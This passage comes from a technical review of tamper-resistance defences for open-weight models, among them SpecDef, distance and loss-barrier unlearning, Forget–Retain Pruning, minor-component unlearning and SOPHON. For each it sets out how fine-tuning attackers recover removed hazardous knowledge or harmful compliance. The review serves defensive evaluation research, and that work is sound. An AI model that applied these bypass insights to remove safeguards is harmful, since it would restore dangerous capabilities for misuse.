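
which divides the same directions by $m$. Since $C\tilde W=W$, the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Treating ten matrices in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, took under 15 seconds.

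We can see why this raises curvature in a model that multiplies an input $x$ by three weights in turn: $a$ from an earlier layer, the enlarged weight $b$ and the inserted weight $c$. The output is $cbax$, and its second derivative with respect to $c$ and $a$ is $bx$, so multiplying $b$ by $m$ also multiplies this entry of the Hessian by $m$.

For matrices, the corresponding block of the Hessian has the form $A\tilde WB$, where $A$ and $B$ depend on the data and the other layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that the Hessian's largest singular value is at least

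$$\sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(\tilde W)\,\sigma_s(B)\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value, and the defender can use whichever $r$ and $s$ give the best bound. The angles $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ measure how well the main directions of neighbouring matrices line up. If the directions for either angle are perpendicular, its cosine is zero and the bound is useless.

Rosati and colleagues use the two layers on either side of the modified pair in their written proof that SpecDef satisfies this bound. That choice doesn't work because the enlargement and the compensation cancel between those layers. Their numerical check uses the inserted layer, where the argument holds. SpecDef therefore adds curvature only in directions that change the enlarged or inserted matrices. If those matrices are held fixed, the loss depends on the other weights as it did before.

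### Faster first, then unstable

Increasing SpecDef's multiplier does not gradually slow Adam. The earlier two-weight model, in which the attacker has to raise the product $ab$ from 1 to 2, shows why. Suppose the defender sets $a=m$ and $b=1/m$, and an idealized Adam adds 0.00001 to each weight at every step.

| Multiplier $m$ | Steps until the product reaches 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 41,000 |
| 10 | about 9,800 |
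| 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | The first step overshoots to 11 |

Adam moves $b$ by the same amount however large $a$ is, but the effect on the output is $a$ times as large, so the multiplier $a$ acts like a higher learning rate. Raising $a$ speeds up training until the steps become too large, and then training breaks down.

Rosati and colleagues intend SpecDef to be used with multipliers large enough to cause this breakdown. They suggest starting with a multiplier equal to the reciprocal of the lowest learning rate that still trains the model. For the limit of about $10^{-6}$ mentioned earlier, that is about one million. In practice, much smaller multipliers were often enough.

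### Tests on language models

In one set of tests, Rosati and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology questions after ELM had removed the knowledge. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and answers. A run ended when the model passed 60 per cent on the relevant test or diverged, meaning its perplexity doubled. They checked every 10 steps and ran each setting three times. The table gives the average number of steps until a run ended for either reason.

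| Multiplier | Biology, rate $10^{-6}$ | Biology, rate $10^{-5}$ | Harmful requests, rate $10^{-6}$ | Harmful requests, rate $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 120, none diverged | 26, none diverged | 293, none diverged | 63, none diverged |
| 1,000 | 176, some diverged | 16, all diverged | 33, some diverged | 13, some diverged |
| 2,500 | 46, all diverged | 10, all diverged | 20, some diverged | 10, some diverged |
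| 10,000 | 13, all diverged | 10, all diverged | 13, some diverged | 10, some diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 10, all diverged | 10, all diverged | 10, all diverged | 10, all diverged |

A multiplier of 2,500 made every run on biology diverge at all five learning rates tested, but on harmful requests only a multiplier of one million did. Smaller multipliers could help the attacker there. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at least one run passed the harmfulness threshold within 20 steps without diverging, while the unprotected model took 293 steps on average.

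Small multipliers can also weaken another defence. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a RepNoise model gave harmful answers to 10 per cent of test questions after 2,597 steps. When SpecDef was added with a multiplier of 1,000, the figure reached 70 per cent after an average of 40 steps, and no run diverged.

GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern when Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful requests with low-rank adapters. Without SpecDef, the model took between 193 and 580 steps to pass the threshold, depending on the learning rate. With a SpecDef multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged by the first check. With a multiplier of 1,000, some runs at the two lower learning rates passed the threshold within 20 steps. The adapters changed only certain matrices in three layers. If SpecDef did not change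 those matrices, the adapters would have had the same gradients as without SpecDef, and the divergence must have come from rounding errors.

SpecDef had little effect on the models' ordinary performance. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on MMLU and three tests of reasoning and common sense differed by no more than one percentage point, and perplexity hardly changed.

The biology tests also covered three optimizers that might cope better with steep directions. Every run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000 with Sophia and 10,000 with AdaHessian. SpecDef's steep directions generally combine many weights, so both optimizers probably fail for the same reason as in the rotated quadratic example. Muon did best, and its runs did not all diverge until the multiplier reached 100,000. At its highest learning rate, it needed 316 steps on the unprotected model but only 140 with a multiplier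 of 1,000.

### Does divergence count as slow recovery?

Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defence, which is reasonable when the user is careless or does harm by accident. Someone who fine-tunes with default settings and gets a broken model has not recovered the capability, and may give up.

A determined attacker, however, has lost only about 10 steps and can restart from the original download with a lower learning rate. The Llama tests covered only learning rates at which the unmodified model trains successfully. Lower rates had failed to restore the biology knowledge within 510 steps. But SpecDef increases the effect of each step, so a rate that is too low for the original model may work for the protected one.

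Rosati and colleagues tested a wider range in an experiment with images. They applied SpecDef to 48 matrices in a version of Stable Diffusion that could no longer imitate Van Gogh, then trained low-rank adapters on Van Gogh-style images. The table shows the percentage by which this model's pictures resembled the style less than an unprotected model's after adapter training. Zero means no protection.

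| Learning rate | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 15.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10.8 | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 8.3 | 8.2 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.4 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 17.3 |

A score of 17.3 means the model produced only black images. The protection held whenever the multiplier times the learning rate was at least 0.1, and it vanished at 0.01 or below. The two-weight example predicts this if the multiplier acts like a higher learning rate. A multiplier ten times larger forces the attacker to use a learning rate ten times lower, so SpecDef delays the attacker only if training at that lower rate is slow or stops working.

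There is some evidence of slower recovery in Llama-3.1-8B. In a test without prior unlearning, Rosati and colleagues multiplied only the top singular value of each chosen matrix by 10,000. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training the modified model took 330 steps on average, including runs that reached the 510-step limit, compared with 93 for the unmodified model. No run diverged. But at $10^{-5}$, the modified model took 30 steps and the unmodified model took 20, so an attacker who picked the better rate would need only about 10 more steps.

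### The cost to other users

SpecDef's steep directions are part of the model, so they interfere with training on any data. A hospital adapting a protected model to its own records would run into the same instability as an attacker. For many developers, this would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the weights.

Rosati and colleagues also report that quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, immediately made protected models numerically unstable. They tested quantization as a way to get around the defence, but many people quantize open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware. Inserting a compensating layer after every matrix would roughly double the size of the model, although changing only a few matrices adds much less. An attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model even larger.

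Rosati and colleagues suggest combining SpecDef with the approach of Zheng and colleagues, so that the steep directions would affect fine-tuning on harmful data but not on harmless data, though they have not tested this. It would work only to the extent that the two kinds of data involve different directions inside the model, and biology useful for medicine may overlap heavily with biology useful for weapons.

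## Does it help to move the weights far from the original model or behind a loss barrier?

Unlearning usually leaves a model close to the original in weight space. A developer could instead release weights that are much further away, or separated from the original by a region of high loss. Image classifiers altered in this way have resisted training that restored other classifiers' ability to classify forgotten images. In language models, distance and barriers have poorly predicted how quickly knowledge returns. The choice of which weights to change matters more, but even well-chosen changes have delayed recovery only modestly when an attacker trains on the forgotten material.

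### Loss barriers and connected models

Take two models with the same architecture and weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Averaging their weights in different proportions gives the models on the straight line between them. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the usual definition of the loss barrier on that line:

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

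If both models have a loss of 2 and the worst model between them has a loss of 5, the barrier is 3. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two models linearly mode connected.

This definition assumes that the two models have about the same loss, but an original model and its unlearned version have very different harmful losses. Suppose the harmful loss is 2 at the original weights and rises steadily to 4 at the unlearned weights. The formula gives a barrier of 1, although the loss would only fall as an attacker moved back along the line. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, instead measure the rise above the higher of the two endpoint losses. That rise is zero in this example, which is more useful for judging a defence.

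Early plots of loss surfaces suggested that each trained network sits in its own basin, with high loss all around. In 2018, two research groups found curves of low loss between separately trained image classifiers, even where the straight line between them had a high barrier. A simple curve of this kind bends towards a third set of weights $\theta_M$:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B.$$

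Training adjusts $\theta_M$ until the loss is low along the whole curve.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found low-loss paths for two other kinds of network, a small image generator and a small model that matches pictures to captions. They moved some layers a little towards the target network, retrained until the loss was low again, then repeated this. Retraining with Adam kept the loss low along the path, while plain gradient descent often failed to when the two networks were far apart.

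Straight lines of low loss are less common. According to Yao and colleagues, they typically appear when two models share the early part of their training, or when someone reorders the neurons of one network to match the other. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so the two share all of the original training. We should therefore expect a barrier between them only if unlearning has changed the weights a lot.

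### Why an attacker may never meet the barrier

Relearning can stop at any weights where the harmful loss is low, and these need not be the original ones. Consider a model with two weights and the harmful loss

$$L(x,y)=(x^2+y^2-1)^2,$$

which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Suppose that the original model is at $(1,0)$ and the unlearned one at $(-2,0)$, where the loss is 9. The straight line between them passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1. But gradient descent with a small learning rate moves from $(-2,0)$ to $(-1,0)$, on the near side of the circle, and recovers the capability before it reaches the rise. An attacker who did want the original weights could then follow the circle at zero loss.

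A large distance can be just as irrelevant. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With $w_1=v_1=1$ and $w_2=v_2=-1$, the output always equals $x$. Swapping the two units changes all four weights but none of the outputs. The two versions are a distance of 4 apart, and halfway between them every weight is zero, so the output is zero too. If the correct output is $x$, a loss barrier separates two copies of the same network.

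Swapping hidden units does not slow training, because gradient descent and Adam make the same updates in the new order. A developer could therefore shuffle an unlearned model's hidden units and move its weights far from the original's, behind a high loss barrier, without making relearning take any more steps. Kiss and colleagues note that reordering can also remove the barrier between very wide networks trained separately, although large barriers remained between their narrower networks.

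A barrier along one line can stop gradient descent only if the loss also rises along every other route to a lower loss. The released weights would then be a bad local minimum, which a defender has little hope of finding in a large network. Distance and barriers could still be useful as signs that unlearning has changed something important, and the first evidence for this came from image classifiers.

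### Forgotten images that return without retraining on them

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten, which gave them an exact reference for successful forgetting. In the main experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane images.

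They chose atypical aeroplanes because a network is unlikely to recognize them unless it has trained on them. A network retrained without the typical aeroplanes still classifies nearly all of them correctly, so recovering accuracy on those would not be evidence of leftover memory. When a network was retrained without the atypical ones, it classified just under 50 per cent of them correctly.

After unlearning, the team fine-tuned each classifier for 10 epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. They then measured accuracy on forgotten images left out of this training. Several unlearning methods had lowered this accuracy to around 50 per cent, close to the reference. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100 per cent, while the reference's accuracy did not change.

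The vulnerable methods included SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers. SCRUB trains the classifier's outputs to differ from the original's on the forget set, random relabelling trains the classifier on random labels for those images, and Circuit Breakers changes its internal activations on them. The result was similar when the 500 forgotten images came from all ten classes.

Because the fine-tuning included none of the forgotten images, the unlearned weights must have kept information about them. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new images instead of the retain set, so returning to familiar training images probably helps to restore the old solution. A simple privacy test for distinguishing forgotten images from images the network had never seen did not reveal the retained information. For SCRUB, its accuracy was 51.6 per cent, where chance is 50.

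Siddiqui and colleagues then compared each unlearned classifier with the original. The methods most vulnerable to recovery had moved the weights least, and there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the SCRUB model and the original. A high barrier separated the retrained reference from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. Two methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights had moved the weights further, produced models separated from the original by a barrier, and resisted recovery somewhat better.

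### Three ways to move away

The team turned these observations into three unlearning methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network a distance of about

$$0.02\times\sqrt{1.1\times10^7}\approx66.$$

Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights $\theta_0$ directly. With a positive constant $c$, it minimizes

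$$L_{D_r}(\theta)-c\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert.$$

Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to build a barrier. It lowers the loss on the retain set at the current weights and raises the loss on both sets at the point halfway back to the original:

$$L_{D_r}(\theta)-0.001\,L_{D_r\cup D_f}\!\left(\frac{\theta+\theta_0}{2}\right).$$

It ignores the second term once the loss at the halfway point exceeds 50.

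On CIFAR-10, the two methods that act on the weights directly resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning was less resistant. It created a larger loss barrier than the other unlearning methods but moved the weights only a short distance from the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does.

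The pattern had exceptions. Connectivity-based fine-tuning resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Weight Dist Reg became easy to reverse on the larger ResNet-34, perhaps because the researchers reused settings chosen for ResNet-18. Both methods also strengthened classifiers already treated with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers, whereas TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, did not.

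The next table compares Weight Distortion with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay. The attack used only the retain set.

| Unlearning method | Unlearning epochs | Test accuracy before attack (%) | Test accuracy after attack (%) | Forget-set accuracy before attack (%) | Forget-set accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
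| Weight decay | 10 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 88.2 | 92.8 | 41.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 90.1 | 43.5 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 45.8 | 58.6 |

Weight Distortion needed only one epoch, but its test accuracy was about nine points lower than that of a classifier that had barely changed. The attacker's fine-tuning restored more than half of the lost accuracy. In general, the methods that best resisted recovery had the lowest test accuracy.

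The experiment does not separate the effect of distance from the effect of erasure. Random noise overwrites details that the network memorized about individual images, and training on the retain set cannot restore them. This would explain why Weight Distortion resists relearning even if distance had no effect. Neither Weight Distortion nor Weight Dist Reg uses the forget set, so both depend on training on the retain set not restoring the forgotten material.

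That condition is easier to meet for odd pictures of aeroplanes than for a dangerous capability. Retraining a language model on general biology may restore much of what the noise removed. The attacks on the classifiers also included at most 100 forgotten images and measured accuracy on others, so they don't show how many steps an attacker with the whole forget set would need.

### Distance without forgetting

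Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the idea in language models. They added random noise to about 10 billion weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which moved the weights a distance of 404 from the original. The model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, and its MMLU score from 78.8 to 74.0. Fine-tuning on the retain set did not raise the cybersecurity score, because the noise had removed almost none of the capability. Judged only by distance and recovery, the model would have seemed robust.

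Ordinary unlearning moves a language model's weights very little. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, NPO moved the weights a distance of about 1 to make the model forget a tenth of the fictional authors in TOFU. One full-sized AdamW step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can cover about 0.35 in a model of that size, so about three such steps could cover the distance back. Pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, moved the same model by more than 100. Chen and colleagues argue that good and bad pruning differ in which weights they remove.

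Their measure, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap, starts with the inputs to each layer. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that carries input $j$ to output $i$, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that input on forget and retain data. A weight's importance to each dataset is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

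$$\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The cosine measures whether the largest changes fall on the most important weights, regardless of the total size of the change.

For example, take two weights of size 1. The first has an input of 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second has the reverse. Their importance is 4 and 0.25 to the forget set, and 0.25 and 4 to the retain set. Changing only the first weight gives a score of about 0.94. Changing both equally gives a score of zero, however large the change, which is why random noise scores close to zero.

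### How well does the alignment gap predict recovery?

To test the score, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of two Llama 3.2 models for one epoch on TOFU's forget and retain sets together. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which is 1 when the model reproduces an answer word for word without being given any of it, and falls as the model needs more of the answer to complete the rest.

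Across 30 models, they report that a larger alignment gap and a greater distance from the original model both went with less recovery, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.36. When they left out the six models made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. On the larger of the two Llama models, also without those six, greater distance went with slightly more recovery, with a correlation of 0.13.

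For the 24 models made with other methods, the rank correlation calculated from the paper's scores for individual models matches the reported −0.10 for distance. For the alignment gap, it is only about −0.3, which is weaker than the paper reports, and rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference.

Much of the trouble comes from RMU. Its models recovered the most, although their alignment scores were often as high as those of NPO models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score separates pruned models from the rest much better than it ranks the rest. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence for the score, and the paper's direct comparisons of pruning methods are a better test of the idea behind it.

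### Why some changes survive training on retained data

If $z_i$ is the $i$-th output of a layer, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j.$$

When input $j$ is zero on all the retain data, this gradient is also zero, so fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't undo any change that unlearning made to the weight. Forget data activates the input, so the gradient is no longer zero and the attacker can repair the weight.

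Few inputs are exactly zero on all retain data. A small input gives the weight a small gradient, but this protects it less against Adam than against plain gradient descent, because Adam rescales small gradients. Adam will move the weight about as far as any other, though not necessarily back towards its old value. The argument also assumes that the layer's inputs stay the same, but they shift as fine-tuning changes earlier layers.

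The choice of attack data made a large difference. In one 3-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU, extraction strength was 0.034 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.058 after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, 0.075 on the forget set alone, and 0.810 on both. A developer who tested the model with only one of the two datasets would have thought it very secure.

### Pruning the weights that matter to the forget set

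Chen and colleagues also used the idea to build a defence, Forget–Retain Pruning. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights by their importance to the forget set, their importance to the retain set and their size, then combines the ranks:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|).$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the second and third ranks count. In the main version, the method sets the top 3 per cent of weights in each row to zero. It changes only the feed-forward layers and requires no training.

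The next table gives extraction strength after fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter model on both sets. The reference model never trained on the forgotten authors.

| Epochs of relearning | Reference | RMU | NPO | Forget–Retain Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
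| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Pruning slowed relearning much more than RMU did, but only slightly more than NPO. The pruned model reached 0.203 after three epochs and the NPO model 0.200 after two, and the gap stayed at about one epoch throughout. The reference learned far more slowly than either, so pruning had not erased everything that helps a model relearn these authors. Pruning also reduced utility more than NPO did. Before relearning, the pruned model's utility score was 0.405, compared with 0.568 for NPO and 0.593 for the reference.

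The attacker's learning rate and optimizer also mattered. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ brought the pruned model to 0.207 in one epoch, about the same as three epochs at the lower rate. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ restored almost nothing in any model, so a test with that optimizer would have made every method look robust.

Distance alone does not determine recovery. Forget–Retain Pruning and Selective Pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons, both moved the weights by about 120. Extraction strength then rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning but only by 0.049 after Forget–Retain Pruning. The Forget–Retain Pruning model also scored lower on utility, at 0.37 compared with 0.50, so some of its resistance may reflect general damage.

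Comparing models of equal utility avoids this problem. In that comparison, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much after RMU as after Forget–Retain Pruning. There is no such comparison with NPO, which did better than RMU in the longer test.

Loss barriers predicted almost nothing about resistance to relearning in Chen and colleagues' tests. They checked 46 unlearned models for a barrier on the line between each one and the original model. All 42 models made with Forget–Retain Pruning, NPO, RMU or gradient difference had a barrier of zero. The other four were made with Selective Pruning, which resisted relearning less than Forget–Retain Pruning did. A model can therefore resist relearning somewhat without any barrier on that line.

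On hazardous knowledge, Forget–Retain Pruning was tested only against fine-tuning on the retain set, which is a weaker attack than fine-tuning on cybersecurity material. Pruning lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, and the score was 41.7 per cent after fine-tuning. MMLU fell by 12 points. The model still retained much of the knowledge, since guessing would score 25 per cent.

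### Changing the minor components of activations

A related defence chooses directions in the model's activations instead of individual weights. Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 on the forget set and split them into principal components. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few dominant components account for most of the variation.

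Gradient ascent mainly changed these dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along them. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. The researchers explain this with a simplified model of training in which the share recovered along component $k$ after $T$ steps is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose the attacker recovers 90 per cent of the change along a dominant component in 10 steps. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same 10 steps would recover about 2 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would take 1,000 steps.

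This is another form of the earlier quadratic surface with a steep and a flat direction, so an optimizer that takes larger steps along flat directions could recover the minor components sooner. The formula also assumes that the weights change only a little.

Xiao and colleagues give a second reason to expect slow recovery. Minor components mostly hold details of individual texts, so the gradients from other texts tend to cancel. This is a good reason to expect that training on some facts will not bring back others. The cancellation offers less protection against an attacker who has the missing facts, because training on them supplies the gradient directly.

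Their method, minor-component unlearning, removes the dominant part of each activation before calculating the forget loss. If $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and $v_1,\dots,v_{K-1}$ are the top principal components, the loss uses

$$h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

in place of the full activation $h$. The forget loss then pushes mainly on the minor components. In the main tests, $K$ was 8 or 32.

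The attack was the same long retraining used to test SAM. The table shows accuracy afterwards on the facts left out of that retraining, with and without minor-component unlearning. The "dates" column covers questions about the years of historical events, for which the retraining lasted 30 epochs.

| Base method | Cybersecurity, without / with (%) | Biology, without / with (%) | Dates, without / with (%) |
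|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 / 53.9 | 49.8 / 48.7 | 64.3 / 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 49.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 39.5 | 37.4 / 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 / 31.6 | 29.7 / 26.4 | 39.4 / 30.9 |

On its own, the method made little difference to hazardous knowledge, but it helped more when combined with CIR, the filter on unlearning updates. Among models with the same accuracy before the attack, adding the method to MLP Breaking with CIR still lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9 to 32.6 per cent on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 per cent on biology.

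The choice of directions also mattered. When the researchers removed 32 random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after the cybersecurity attack was 37.6 per cent, no better than without the method. On biology, removing only two dominant directions raised accuracy after the attack to 36.7 per cent, so a poor choice of $K$ can make the defence worse than CIR alone.

Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack to target the method. It trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on four fifths of the facts. Accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity facts rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 per cent. They call this attack stronger, but it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, which had reached 31.6 per cent. The attack is also unlikely in practice, because someone who has the original model does not need to restore the unlearned one.

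### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri looked for paths between two unlearned versions of the same model along which the retain loss stays low and the forget loss stays high. They often found one when the versions differed only in their random seeds. The loss barriers were larger when the versions were trained with different types of optimizer or with the training examples in a different order.

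Along one path between two connected RMU models, the scores for remembered text barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage went from one end of its scale to the other. Two models with no loss barrier between them may therefore not both withstand the same attack.

Cheng and Amiri also tested models along the straight line between the original weights and the unlearned weights. Models could behave much like the original for much of the way, then forget quickly over a short stretch. If that stretch is near the unlearned end, an attacker moving the weights back along the line would regain the capability long before reaching the original weights.

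Their one test of relearning used models that had unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material. They averaged the weights of two NPO models and three points on a path between them, then fine-tuned the result on Wikipedia text. The averaged model kept its low score better than a single NPO model did. The researchers attribute this to a smoother loss surface, much as Fan and colleagues do for weight averaging. They did not fine-tune on cybersecurity text, so the test is better evidence about accidental recovery than about a deliberate attack.

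### Moving the weights without changing the outputs

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, combine distance with small gradients. Their defence uses weight teleportation, which moves the weights a long way while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. Between ordinary unlearning steps, it lowers

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\rVert^2-\beta\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

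WARP's first term shrinks the gradients of forgotten examples, and its second rewards distance from the original weights. WARP is a privacy defence, although both terms resemble defences against relearning. The attacker it is meant to stop has both the original and the unlearned model, and uses the difference between them to identify or reconstruct the forgotten data.

How much WARP helped against that attacker depended on the unlearning method. In one test, the attacker tried to tell forgotten images from new ones, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. WARP lowered the attacker's score from 0.659 to 0.533 for one method, but only from 0.721 to 0.705 for another. Maheri and colleagues leave for future work the case where further training reverses the unlearning.

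WARP's effect on relearning would depend on how it moves the weights. One version rescales the network's internal units, which can speed up or slow down an attacker, as the earlier two-weight example showed. Reordering the units also preserves the network's outputs, but it would not change the number of steps needed to relearn.

The main version is more promising. It changes a layer's weights only in directions in which the layer's inputs on retain data have almost no component. The gradient from a retain example lies along that example's input, so plain gradient descent on the retain set could do little to reverse the change while the inputs stay the same. Training on forget data would produce gradients in the directions of the change, just as it does for the pruned weights. Adam could move the weights in those directions even without forget data, because it rescales each weight's update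 separately, which changes the direction of the step.

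## Can training against simulated attacks make recovery slow?

The defences described so far rely on a property of the loss surface or the weights, such as flatness or distance, to slow relearning. A developer can instead simulate an attack, measure how well it worked, and adjust the weights until such attacks fail. Models trained this way have withstood some attacks for hundreds of steps. The protection has often been much weaker against attacks unlike the simulated ones, and one leading method substantially reduces the model's general ability.

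### Self-destructing models

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022). They wanted a model that would be no easier to adapt to a harmful task than a randomly initialized network, but would still do its intended job. Their method reverses meta-learning, in which researchers choose starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly.

The test used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies. The model had to predict each person's profession but resist learning to predict gender. During training, the developer's simulated attacks lasted up to 16 steps. The real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps, using the best settings found in a search, and taught the model to predict gender about as well as the same training taught a randomly initialized network. A version trained with no simulated attack steps gave no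 protection.

Henderson and colleagues' result is now mostly of historical interest. They varied how much data the attacker had but did not measure how many steps recovery took. They also left open whether the protection would carry over to other datasets, other fine-tuning methods or larger models.

### SOPHON

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger image models. They pretrained a classifier on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10. Their algorithm simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer, at randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes. It then changes the starting weights so that the fine-tuned copies do worse on CIFAR-10, and alternates these changes with ordinary training on ImageNette.

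Maximizing the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, made training unstable. The gradient of this loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$, which grows as the model gets worse. SOPHON instead minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient has size $p$ and shrinks as the model forgets. NPO's shrinking factor solves the same problem in unlearning.

In the main test, 20 epochs of fine-tuning (5,000 steps) raised the protected classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 10.0 per cent, the same as guessing, to only 14.3 per cent. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7 per cent, and the unprotected classifier reached 84.9 per cent. Protection lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent.

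That test used gradient descent with momentum, and SOPHON was weaker against three optimizers that adapt their step size. With Adadelta, the protected classifier reached 56.4 per cent after 20 epochs, whereas training from scratch took five epochs to reach 59.7. After 30 more epochs, the protected classifier averaged 78.8 per cent with Adadelta, 75.6 with Adam and 49.8 with Adagrad. The Adagrad figure had a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs, so some runs must have recovered far more than others.

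This matches the earlier plateau example, in which small gradients stop momentum but have much less effect on Adam. SOPHON's simulated attacks used Adam, so its weakness against Adam can't be explained by the optimizer's absence from training. But the simulated attacks lasted only 50 steps, while the extended real attack with Adam lasted about 12,500. Deng and colleagues point out that recovery still took about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch.

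### TAR's two loops

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, brought this kind of training to an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3 Instruct. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary unlearning step that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. They then look for weights that solve

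$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

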